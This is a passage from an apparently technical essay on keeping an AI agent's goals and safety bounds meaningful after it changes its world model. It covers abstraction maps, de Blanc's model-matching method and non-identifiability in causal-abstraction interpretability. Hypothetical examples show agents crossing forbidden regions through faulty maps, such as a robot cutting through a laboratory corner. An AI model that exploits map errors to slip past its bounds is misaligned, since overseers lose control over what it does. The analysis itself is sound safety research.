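If the fine model is available in full, an algorithm can construct both the coarse model and the map. Partition refinement, which Dean and Givan adapted for Markov decision processes, begins by grouping fine states that have the same label, such as "forbidden" or "allowed". It then splits any group containing two states that differ, under some action, in their probability of moving to another group. It repeats this until no group needs splitting, and the map sends each fine state to its group.

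For example, suppose a robot can move one square left or right along a row of five floor squares, and only square 5 is in the laboratory. The initial groups are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}. In the first group, only square 4 is next to the laboratory, so the algorithm separates it. Square 3 is now the only member of its group next to square 4, so the algorithm separates it too, and then separates square 2 for the same reason. The algorithm ends with five groups of one square each, so the map is exact but the coarse model is the same as the fine model.

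*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, avoids much of this splitting because its method requires only the simulation condition. It builds on the 1994 work on model checking and abstraction, in which a person still had to choose the map. The new method derives an initial map from the program's text by collecting the elementary conditions in the program and in the property to be proved, such as x < y or y = 2, and grouping states that satisfy the same conditions. In one of the paper's examples, x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions are x < y, x = y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values fall into five groups, one of which contains (0, 0) and (1, 1).

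The algorithm then builds a coarse model that has a step between two groups whenever the program has a step between some member of one and some member of the other. This guarantees the simulation condition, so the algorithm can proceed as follows:

1. Check the property in the coarse model. If it holds there, it holds in the program, and the algorithm stops.
2. If it fails, take the counterexample, a path through the coarse model that violates the property, and try to follow it in the program. If the program can take this path, the algorithm reports a real error and stops.
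3. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Find where the program can no longer follow it, split a group there so that this path disappears, and return to the first step.

A traffic light shows how a spurious counterexample arises. Suppose the property is that the light always turns red again, and the coarse model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The change from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the coarse model contains a path that stays at "go" forever, even though the real light always turns red again. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the path.

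How the algorithm splits a state affects how many rounds of refinement it needs. Suppose a robot starts on square 1 of a corridor and can reach square 2, but shelves cut it off from square 3, the only square next to the laboratory. A coarse model that treats the corridor as one state contains a spurious path into the laboratory. Splitting the corridor into {1, 2} and {3} is enough to prove that the robot can't get in, but splitting it into {1} and {2, 3} leaves another spurious path, so the algorithm needs a second round. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a counterexample is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They use a faster method that may split more than necessary.

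Clarke and colleagues tested the technique on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 10,000 lines of code. Two existing model checkers had failed to verify it. The new program abstracted 144 variables, performed three refinement steps and found a subtle error in the design. For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, they guarantee that the procedure ends with either a proof or a real counterexample.

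The map is sound on every state of the fine model, including states that no test would reach. But someone must specify which fine states count as forbidden before either partition refinement or the counterexample method can start. Clarke and colleagues' theorem requires each elementary condition in the property to have the same truth value throughout a group of fine states, so each condition must already be true or false in every fine state.

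### A program learns it from data

Reinforcement learning often has to work without a written fine model. A common theoretical setting is the block Markov decision process, in which a small number of hidden states generate the rich observations, such as camera images, that the agent sees. Each observation is assumed to come from only one hidden state, which guarantees that a map from observations to hidden states exists, so the learner only has to find it. But the hidden states it recovers are unnamed, and nothing in the images marks one of them as "laboratory".

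*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* learns a map for an environment with continuous states and unknown dynamics. The method runs a policy already trained by reinforcement learning and records what happens. It then trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, on these records. This produces a finite coarse model that existing model checkers can analyse, a map φ from real states to coarse ones, a map from coarse actions back to real ones, and a simplified policy that runs in both the environment and the coarse model.

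The method assumes that rewards lie in a known range, that the environment is ergodic, and that φ preserves labels. Ergodic roughly means that, under any fixed policy, the environment settles into the same long-run pattern of state visits wherever it starts. Every task that restarts after each episode meets this condition. Preserving labels means that φ maps a state labelled "forbidden" to a coarse state with the same label. This is easy to arrange if the environment supplies the labels, because the coarse state can include a copy of them.

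The guarantee depends on two errors:

L_R = E |r₁(s, a) − r₀(φ(s), a)|

L_P = E D(s, a)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the fine and coarse rewards, and D(s, a) is half the L1 distance between the fine and coarse probabilities of the next coarse state. The expectation E is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. These are the reward and transition errors of an approximate homomorphism, with an average in place of the maximum.

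The paper uses averages because the maximum over all states is often infeasible to measure. An average can be estimated from samples with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that the estimate is close to the true value with high probability. The paper scales rewards to lie between −½ and ½, so the reward error in any state is at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,500 independent samples are enough to estimate the average reward error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states.

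### Average error and worst-case error

An average over visited states suits the paper's purpose of verifying an existing policy. It is much less reassuring if the agent then uses the learned map to choose a new policy.

Suppose a corner of the laboratory lies between two stretches of corridor. During training, the delivery robot took the long way round and strayed into this corner only once in 10,000 steps. The learned map wrongly assigns the corner to the corridor, so it is wrong on 0.01% of the visited states, an error rate most tests would accept. The robot then plans the fastest deliveries that avoid the laboratory according to the map. Cutting the corner saves time and the pulled-back bound allows it, so the robot enters the forbidden laboratory on every trip. If a trip takes 20 steps and one of them is in the corner, the map is now wrong on 5% of the visited states, 500 times the measured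 rate.

In general, if the new policy visits no state more than C times as often as the old one did, its average error is at most C times the measured average. In the example, C is at least 500. If the new policy reaches a state that the old one never visited, no finite C exists and the measurement puts no bound on the error there. This is likely after an ontological crisis, because an agent with a new model often finds new actions, as did the one that learned to send its load away without the cart.

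The robot can exploit an error in the map without knowing that the map is wrong. A goal bound usually matters because it forbids something that would otherwise increase reward. The states that a faulty map wrongly exempts from the bound may therefore offer especially high reward, and a planner that searches for reward will tend to find them.

Preserving the labels would prevent this particular mistake, since the environment would label the corner as part of the laboratory. An agent in a crisis has no such labels for the states of its new model. It could still check every state for other errors, because its new model is a fine model that it can inspect. It could learn a candidate map from samples, have a solver search the model for a state where the transition condition fails, add that state to the samples and repeat until the solver shows that no such state remains. If the solver could handle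 a model of that size, this would establish the condition throughout the new model. The map could still put the laboratory in the wrong place, because the model contains no independent record of where the laboratory is.

### Which model comes first

Partition refinement, counterexample-guided refinement and the learned abstractions all build the coarse model from the fine model or from data about it. The goal or property also comes with labels on the fine states, so it needs no separate translation step. When Clarke and colleagues' algorithm splits a coarse state, both parts keep its labels, because those labels came from the fine states. The AI that discovers carbon-14 has only the old label, "carbon", and no labels on the fine states.

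Engineers often write the specification before the program, so the coarse model comes first, as it does for an AI that later adopts a new model of physics. But engineers write the program to meet the specification. They choose data structures to represent its concepts, and if the proof fails, they can change the program. The map records a decision someone made while building the fine model. An AI adopts a new model of physics because it predicts better or takes less computation, and nobody has arranged for its variables to represent the things the old goal was about.

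Such an AI could still use these algorithms on its new model. It could take its sensor readings as the initial labels and run partition refinement to obtain a coarse model that makes the same distinctions among readings. Its goal would still be defined only on its old coarse model, so it would have to work out which states of that model correspond to which states of the computed one.

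## Inferring the map by matching the structure of two models

An agent whose observations contradict its old model can't rely on the existence theorem for a map, but it can still compare the old model with the new one. In the 2011 paper that posed the problem, de Blanc also proposes a way to compute the map φ from that comparison. The agent looks for the map under which the two models behave most alike. This method needs no labels on the new states, and neither model has to be a finer version of the other.

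### Two models with the same sensors and motors

De Blanc's finite state models have a finite set of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. The new state depends, possibly at random, on the motor symbol and the previous state, and the sensor symbol depends, also possibly at random, on the current state alone. This is close to a Markov decision process with sensor readings added and the reward left out. A later essay, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, restates the problem for Markov decision processes.

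Matrices describe the model completely. For each motor symbol x, column j of the matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent sends x in state j. Column j of the matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in state j. The old model's matrices are T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ˣ and A₁.

The two models must use the same motor and sensor symbols, which de Blanc treats as fixed properties of the agent's body. These symbols are the only link between the models. "Left" is the same command in both, and "I see a wall" is the same reading, regardless of which hidden states each model uses.

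He sets three requirements for φ:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled the states.
- If the two models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names of their states, φ should be an isomorphism, that is, the renaming that turns one into the other.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

De Blanc includes the second requirement as a special case of the third, though it seems unnecessary because an agent has no reason to switch to a model identical to its old one. He defends the third by arguing that both models describe the same reality and should therefore resemble each other.

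Since his φ returns probabilities and not a single old state, the translated utility of a new state s is an average,

U₁(s) = Σ φ(z | s) U₀(z), summed over all old states z.

A second map, φ⁻¹, takes each old state to a distribution over new states. Despite the notation, it need not be an inverse of φ.

### Scoring a pair of maps

The procedure searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent translates its current state into the old model with φ, applies the old model's transition, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form, this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also match on the sensors, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

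To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

It is zero when the two agree. If one outcome is certain to happen, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the approximation gives to that outcome, so it becomes infinite if the approximation rules out what actually happens. The divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

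Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sensor terms here follow the paper's prose. Its printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in place of A₁φ⁻¹, but the dimensions in those products do not match. For example, A₀ outputs sensor readings, but φ⁻¹ takes only old states as input.

This objective rewards the closest available match. The related definition of a "linear ontology translation" in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is stricter because the translation must reproduce the old ontology's description exactly.

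### The corridor with a fifth location

De Blanc tested the procedure on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four locations. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

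The old model predicts that three moves to the right take the agent from the left end to the right end. In the real corridor, the sensors still read "neither" after three moves. This observation is impossible under the old model, but de Blanc's procedure can still return an answer.

He minimized the objective by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and makes small changes as long as they improve the score. The search found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. He ran it ten times and published only the best result. Each row of this table shows where φ sends one of the new locations, and the last column gives the weight with which that location returns to itself after applying φ and then φ⁻¹.

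| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Returns to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second map, φ⁻¹, spreads the two old middle locations over the new ones:

| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
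| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sensor terms largely determine where φ sends the end locations. Only old location 1 gives the reading "left end", so φ must send new location 1 there to predict its reading correctly. For the same reason, it must send new location 5 to old location 4. The other three new locations all read "neither", so φ must send them to old locations 2 and 3. Those two old locations give the same reading, so the transition terms have to determine which new locations go to each.

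φ splits the new middle location almost evenly between old locations 2 and 3 because sending it entirely to either one would make the divergence infinite. Suppose φ sent it entirely to old location 2. In the old model, a move to the left would then lead to location 1, which φ⁻¹ translates as new location 1. The agent actually arrives at new location 2, so the simulation would give the true outcome a probability of zero. Sending the middle location entirely to old location 3 causes the same problem for moves to the right. With the published split, the simulation gives the true outcome of a move to the left a probability of 0.496 × 0.715, or about 0.355, which adds about 1.04 to the total divergence. The total for the published maps is about 6.9, of which the sensor terms contribute less than 0.02.

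De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is fair for the old model's four locations, which return to themselves with weights of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. (The matrix he prints for this round trip has an entry of 0.137 that should be 0.001, since its column otherwise adds up to more than 1.) But the new model's middle location returns to itself with a weight of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as each of its neighbours than as itself. Some loss is unavoidable when five locations are translated into four and back, because the five return weights can add up to at most 4. In the new model they add up to about 3.7.

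Averaging the old utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1 with φ gives new utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc had allowed that the agent might conceivably stop one step short of the end instead, because the corridor is longer than expected. The sensor terms rule this out, since the reading one step short is "neither".

But this test is easy, because "stand at the right end" picks out the same situations as "make the sensors read 'right end'", and a goal about sensor readings needs no map between the two models. The procedure is needed for goals that depend on differences the sensors do not register.

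### A bound that ends in the middle

Suppose the agent also has a bound, which de Blanc does not consider: "stay within the first two locations". In the old model, locations 3 and 4 are forbidden. Applying the published φ gives each new location a forbidden weight:

| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on forbidden old locations | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 1 |

The map gives no clear verdict on the new middle location. The agent could permit a location if more than half of its weight falls on permitted ones, and then the middle is permitted by a margin of 0.007. However, the corridor looks the same from either end, so the mirror image of the published solution has exactly the same score. In the mirror image the weights are 0.496 on old location 2 and 0.503 on old location 3, and the same rule forbids the middle. (The general reasons why several maps can fit equally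 well go beyond this example.)

A stricter rule would forbid any location with some forbidden weight, however small. This would settle the status of the middle location, but it would make the bound depend on small weights left over from the search. The published φ⁻¹ contains one such weight, 0.014 from old location 2 to new location 1. Moving that weight to new location 3 would lower the total score by about 0.07, so the hill-climbing had probably not quite reached a minimum. A similar leftover weight in φ could forbid a location that the agent has good reason to consider safe.

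The agent could also treat the weight as a cost. If the old bound limited the total discounted cost, and each step outside the first two locations had a cost of 1, then each step in the new middle location has a cost of 0.496. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the limit is 3. In the old model, an agent that starts at location 2 and alternates between locations 2 and 3 incurs a total cost of about 4.74, which exceeds the limit. In the new model, alternating between locations 2 and 3 has a total cost of about 2.35, so the agent may do it forever.

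Averaging suits some goals better than others. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that the agent preferred to be further to the right, the translated utilities would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which gives the middle location a reasonable intermediate value. An agent that wants to reach the right end can also tolerate an imprecise map of the middle, because it only needs to identify its destination. A bound, however, must classify each location as allowed or forbidden, and an average that makes a location "half forbidden" doesn't do that.

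The weight of 0.496 expresses doubt about what the bound meant, not about where the agent is, since the agent may be certain that it is standing in the middle. In the old corridor, "at most one step from the left end" and "in the left half" described the same two locations. In the new corridor, the first phrase excludes the middle location and the second includes only half of it. The discovery does not resolve this doubt either, because an agent that needed four moves to cross the corridor instead of three has learned that there is an extra location, but not which one it is.

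Computing φ also doesn't make the preservation theorems apply. They need a map that sends each new state to a single old state, so suppose the agent rounds the weights and sends the middle to old location 2. When it moves right from new location 2 to the middle, φ maps both ends of the move to old location 2. The old model has no step from location 2 to itself, so the simulation condition fails. Rounding the other way causes the same problem between the middle and new location 4, and no single-valued map that agrees with the sensors meets the condition. In this corridor, an agent that starts at the left end and always moves left when φ puts it at old location 2 will still stay within the bound, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

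### Limits and objections

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is defined only for a certain class of ontologies and is not computationally tractable for large ones. The two maps in the corridor example have 40 entries in total. A model with 20 two-valued variables has about a million states, so a map between two models of that size would have more than a trillion entries. De Blanc leaves several extensions to others, including replaced sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, continuous models, and efficient searches over models with more internal structure.

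He also suggests reframing the problem so that the agent has a single model in which only some states have utilities, and generalizes from those to the rest. For the bound in the corridor, the agent would start with two permitted locations at the left and two forbidden ones at the right. It would still need a principle for deciding whether the location in between is permitted.

Two comments on the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* are more critical. One commenter agrees that the problem is important but considers the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. Nobody in the thread answers this objection, though de Blanc partly anticipates it in his paper by saying that he aims to open the subject, not to close it. *Ontology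 Identification Problem In Computational Agents* supports working on easy cases before anyone has a general theory, such as those in which a known law connects the old categories to the new ones. That is a reasonable defence of the method as research, but it would not justify relying on the method for a bound, since even a corridor with one extra location produces a case that the method can't decide.

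The other commenter likes the idea of matching models by how well they simulate each other, but asks why de Blanc chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is not symmetric, since D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ, and the commenter wonders whether an AI using it would behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The full objective avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it has one term for the old model's simulation of the new one and a matching term for the reverse. Swapping the two models, along with φ and φ⁻¹, therefore leaves the total unchanged.

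But de Blanc gives no reason for preferring this measure to others, and the choice affects the result. The infinite penalty for ruling out a true outcome pushes φ to divide the middle location between two old ones. The L1 distance between two distributions, which the approximate preservation theorem uses, is at most 2. Sending the middle location entirely to one side would then carry a finite penalty, and the search could at least consider a map under which the bound has a definite answer.

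## Why many maps pass the same test

In de Blanc's corridor, two mirror-image maps had the same score, so the search had no basis for choosing between them. The exact conditions of the preservation theorems leave the same kind of choice open, so the problem is not limited to symmetrical buildings or imperfect scoring rules.

### A second map for the cart

The maps φ(x, y) = x, which tracks the cart's position, and φ(x, y) = y, which tracks the load's position, are both homomorphisms. Under the second map, "stay" leaves y unchanged and "move" flips it, as the coarse model requires. The new action, "unhitch-and-send", also flips y, so it counts as "move" under φ = y, although it counted as "stay" under φ = x. A homomorphism allows either classification. The cost condition holds by construction, as it does for every map, and the cost of a state is now y instead of x.

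| State | Visited before the discovery | Under φ = x | Under φ = y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), both in the yard | yes | Yard | Yard |
| (1,1), both in the street | yes | Street | Street |
| (0,1), only the load in the street | no | Yard | Street |
| (1,0), only the cart in the street | no | Street | Yard |

Until the agent found the new action, it had only seen the cart and the load together, so its past observations fit both maps equally well. The theorems also hold under both maps, but once the cart and the load separate, the maps give opposite results for the bound "never in Street". An agent that only stays or sends its load back and forth provably never enters the Street if φ = x, but enters it the first time it sends the load away if φ = y.

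This tie depends partly on the cart's odd mechanics, in which moving the cart brings a separated load back the other way. If an unhitched load instead stays where it is, "move" leads from (0,1) to (1,1). The load is in the street before and after, so the action changes nothing under φ = y, although "move" always changes the state in the old model. If old actions must keep their old meaning, φ = y fails and only φ = x remains. But φ = x passes because the agent drives the cart, which has no bearing on the purpose of the bound. If the load is a tank of chlorine, φ = x is the dangerous map because it ignores where the tank is. A homomorphism may also rename actions state by state, and φ = y passes again if, in (0,1), "unhitch-and-send" counts as "move" and "move" counts as "stay".

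### How many maps there are

Suppose the agent discovers k features that have always moved together, such as a cart, a load and a driver, each of which is in the yard or in the street. A fine state is a list of k zeros and ones, so there are 2^k fine states. As in the original example, "stay" changes nothing and "move" flips every feature. The agent has seen only the all-zeros state, which it called Yard, and the all-ones state, which it called Street.

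A map respects the old actions if "stay" keeps the coarse state the same and "move" always changes it. Pair each state with its opposite, in which every feature has the other value. "Move" goes back and forth within a pair, so one member must count as Yard and the other as Street. There are 2^(k−1) pairs. The old labels settle the pair of all zeros and all ones. Each of the other 2^(k−1) − 1 pairs leaves a free choice between two options, and no choice affects another, so the number of maps is

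2^(2^(k−1) − 1).

The number of these maps is 2 for k = 2, 8 for k = 3 and 2^511, which has 154 digits, for k = 10. All of them are exact homomorphisms, whatever new deterministic actions the agent has found, because any action either changes the coarse state and counts as "move", or leaves it alone and counts as "stay".

For a cart, a load and a driver, three of the eight maps each follow a single feature. Another follows the majority, and another classifies a state as Street when an odd number of the three are in the street. The last three reverse one feature, a different one in each map, and then follow the majority. In any state where the cart, load and driver are not all in the same place, four maps classify the state as Yard and four as Street.

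The number of maps that pass depends on how strict the test is. For a forbidden region, a map only has to meet the simulation condition, and this coarse model allows every step between its two states, so any map with the right old labels passes. A stricter test would require every action, old or new, to have one meaning in all states. If the agent can switch each feature separately, then each switch must either always change the verdict or never change it. Each map that passes this test is based on an odd-sized group of features and labels a state Street when an odd number of the features in that group are in the street. There are 2^(k−1) such groups. The strictest test in the table admits only maps that follow a single feature.

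| What the map must satisfy | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right old labels | 4 | 64 | 2^1022 |
| Also, old actions keep their meaning | 2 | 8 | 2^511 |
| Also, every action has one meaning in all states | 2 | 4 | 512 |
| Also, the map follows a single feature | 2 | 3 | 10 |

A stricter test is not always safer. The cautious map puts the agent in the Street whenever either the cart or the load is there. An agent that obeys φ = x and φ = y at once is using this map, and a designer who learned that the cart and the load can separate might well prefer it. The map has the right old labels and meets the simulation condition, but every stricter test in the table rejects it because "move" takes (0,1) to (1,0), and both states count as Street.

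These numbers come from a model with only two states and a lot of symmetry. A richer old model would exclude more maps, as the more realistic mechanics did for the cart.

### The same objection in philosophy

In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. For example, we can number any five objects from 1 to 5 in any order. If we call two of them "adjacent" when their numbers are consecutive, the objects form a row. We can define a relation in the same way for any other pattern that five objects can form. Claiming that some relation with a given pattern exists therefore adds little to the claim that there are five objects. To claim more, we have to specify which relation we mean, and we can't do that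 by describing structure alone.

An agent in an ontological crisis is somewhat better off because it can't invent relations: its fine model already fixes which states lead to which. But it still has to decide which variable of that model the old word "Street" referred to.

Hilary Putnam made a related argument about computation in 1988. Suppose a rock passes through four different physical states in four seconds. If we label the first and third states A and the others B, the rock has run a program that alternates between A and B. By this standard, almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that such arguments treat a program's state as one unstructured item and place few constraints on the map. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program's state has several components. On his account,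 a system runs the program only if it has a part for each component and the parts affect one another as the components do, including under inputs that the system never receives.

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, but φ = y satisfies them. The load is a real part of the system, and the map correctly predicts what every action would do in every state.

### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers meet the same difficulty in real systems when they try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network uses. In one approach, called causal abstraction, they treat a proposed algorithm as the coarse model and the network as the fine one, then look for a map between them.

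The search centres on an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons output) into an equally long list of new variables. Researchers then assign some of these variables to each step of the algorithm. Together, the alignment map and the assignment serve as a refinement map, since they turn a state of the network into a state of the algorithm.

The test swaps values between inputs. Suppose the network must complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is Juana. A proposed algorithm determines whether the giver is named first or second, and outputs the other name. Researchers run the network on this sentence, but replace the values of the variables assigned to "who gives" with their values from another sentence, in which the person named first is the giver. With the same replacement,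 the algorithm would output Kristi. The network passes the trial if it also outputs Kristi. Its interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of held-out trials it passes.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test excludes nothing if the alignment map can be any reversible function. For any algorithm and any network, some alignment map passes every trial, provided that five assumptions hold:

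- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
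- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge exceptions. In support of the second, they prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights satisfy it with probability 1.

The proof relies on states that the network never reaches by itself. The inputs produce only countably many patterns of activation, while a real-valued variable has uncountably many possible values. The alignment map can give each pattern its own code number in every one of the new variables, so that any single variable identifies the whole pattern. Swapping then creates mixtures of codes that no input produces. The algorithm assigns an answer to each mixture. By the third assumption, some activations produce that answer, and because the network is continuous, so do all activations close enough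 to them. Uncountably many of these activation patterns are unused, and the map sends each mixture to one of them.

The cart example allows the same kind of freedom in choosing a map. Past observations fix the map on the states the system has visited, and the map can assign the other states in any way needed to pass the test.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. They first used a small three-layer network that receives two pairs of vectors and reports whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. With linear alignment maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the equality checks were easier to find early in the network. With more flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.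 The most complex map reached over 80% even on a network with random weights. Guessing would already do fairly well because the task has only two possible answers, but a random network should provide no evidence for any particular algorithm.

The experiments on sentences about givers used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights at every size. They could also align the algorithm with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though with lower accuracy.

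Random networks do not solve the task. This violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not predict these results. The alignment map may have learned part of the task, which could explain them. Sutter and colleagues suspect this even of some linear maps, whose scores exceeded the network's own accuracy.

They also stress that a map may exist even if no one can learn it from limited data, and they compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the learned map did poorly on the test sentences. On the comparison task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map for another algorithm, which begins by copying the first vector. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were too small for that algorithm.

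Simpler maps are enough later in training. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An alignment map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only on the fully trained model. This pattern suggests that an alignment deserves more trust if a simple map achieves it, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. Researchers never resolved the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity in an older method, which trains a small "probe" to read a variable from a network's activations.

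Testing on new cases, as with the unfamiliar names, can expose a map that has only memorized its training data, but it can't expose φ = y, because that map is correct about the load in every case.

### Restricting the maps

An obvious response is to allow only some maps. Geiger and colleagues, who discuss the theorem, want such restrictions when the purpose is to explain or predict what a network does. But they are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible translation, however contrived, because such a translation in principle gives researchers perfect control over the network.

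They illustrate the difference with two circuits for the comparison task. A stepwise circuit checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches and compares the results. A shortcut circuit checks the first pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs without checking the second pair separately. The result for the first pair and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible translation turns the shortcut circuit into the stepwise one. Under this translation, some simple changes to the stepwise circuit become complicated changes to the shortcut circuit. To set the first comparison to "same", researchers would have to fix one component of the shortcut circuit and rewire another to ignore the first pair.

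Such a translation may not help much with new cases. Geiger and colleagues point out that we usually want to predict how a system will behave on untried inputs or after further training. They argue that a map is more useful for this if it relies on variables native to how the system works. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict whether a language model can handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. They expect the right restriction on maps to depend on the system and the task.

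They also remark that the unrestricted maps are hard to find, since even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. This is true only of the algorithm whose accuracy stayed near 50%. Reversible networks learned maps with high accuracy for the other algorithms on the comparison task and for the sentences about givers.

Most researchers in this area already use only linear maps. This restriction may exclude some correct maps, because small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction may exclude few correct maps in those models.

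Its protection is also limited, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a hypothetical example that adds one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but no other part of the model uses it, so the model behaves exactly as before. In the same layer, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear alignment map can define a new variable halfway between this direction and the extra neuron. Swapping the variable's value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can then change "is" to "are", as if the model used plural verbs for women.

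Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever a layer has a direction that separates the inputs, a direction that steers the output, and enough distance between the relevant groups of activations. They also found such maps in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, the map made the model appear to follow the invented rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. In Llama3.1-8b, they used a map to find a variable that seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. When they removed the two dimensions containing this variable, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model apparently hardly needs those dimensions for addition, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

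Rotations without the extra adjustment did less well in these experiments, so a tighter restriction does help. But a version of the theorem covers rotations too, under stricter assumptions.

Two other papers support a cautious reading of the test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the alignment maps between two given models as non-unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the low-level model each high-level variable is located.

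### What would justify a restriction for goals

Interpretability researchers have reason to restrict maps because a poor map of a network will eventually lead them to a wrong prediction about what the network does. An agent in an ontological crisis gets no such correction, because it already predicts with a fine-grained model. When it sends its load away, it correctly expects the state (0,1) under either map. The maps differ only on whether that state counts as Street, and no observation of the yard can settle this.

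A preference for simplicity is more helpful. With ten features, it could reduce the 2^511 candidate maps to ten. It is also somewhat justified for goals, since people usually state bounds in terms of ordinary objects. A designer is more likely to have meant "keep the load out of the street" than "keep an even number of these seven things in the street". But the cart and the load are equally ordinary, and φ = x and φ = y are equally simple. Nine of the ten simple maps are wrong if the designer meant just one of the features, and all ten are wrong if the designer meant that none of the ten should be in the street.

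The agent could also require that the map use only variables on which its new model's predictions depend. This would exclude the extra neuron that nothing reads. It would not help with the cart, because the new model's predictions depend on both the cart's place and the load's place.

How the agent used to apply the old label might decide between the maps. Suppose it told Yard from Street with a position sensor bolted to the cart. When the load leaves on its own, the sensor still reads "yard", so de Blanc's sensor terms would select φ = x. This preserves the agent's old use of the word, but it serves the purpose of the bound only if the engineers cared about the cart. They may have wanted to keep the load off the street, and put the sensor on the cart because the load and the cart always travelled together. The agent's models describe where the cart and the load go, but need not include why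 the engineers put the sensor on the cart.

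## Concepts that are guaranteed to translate

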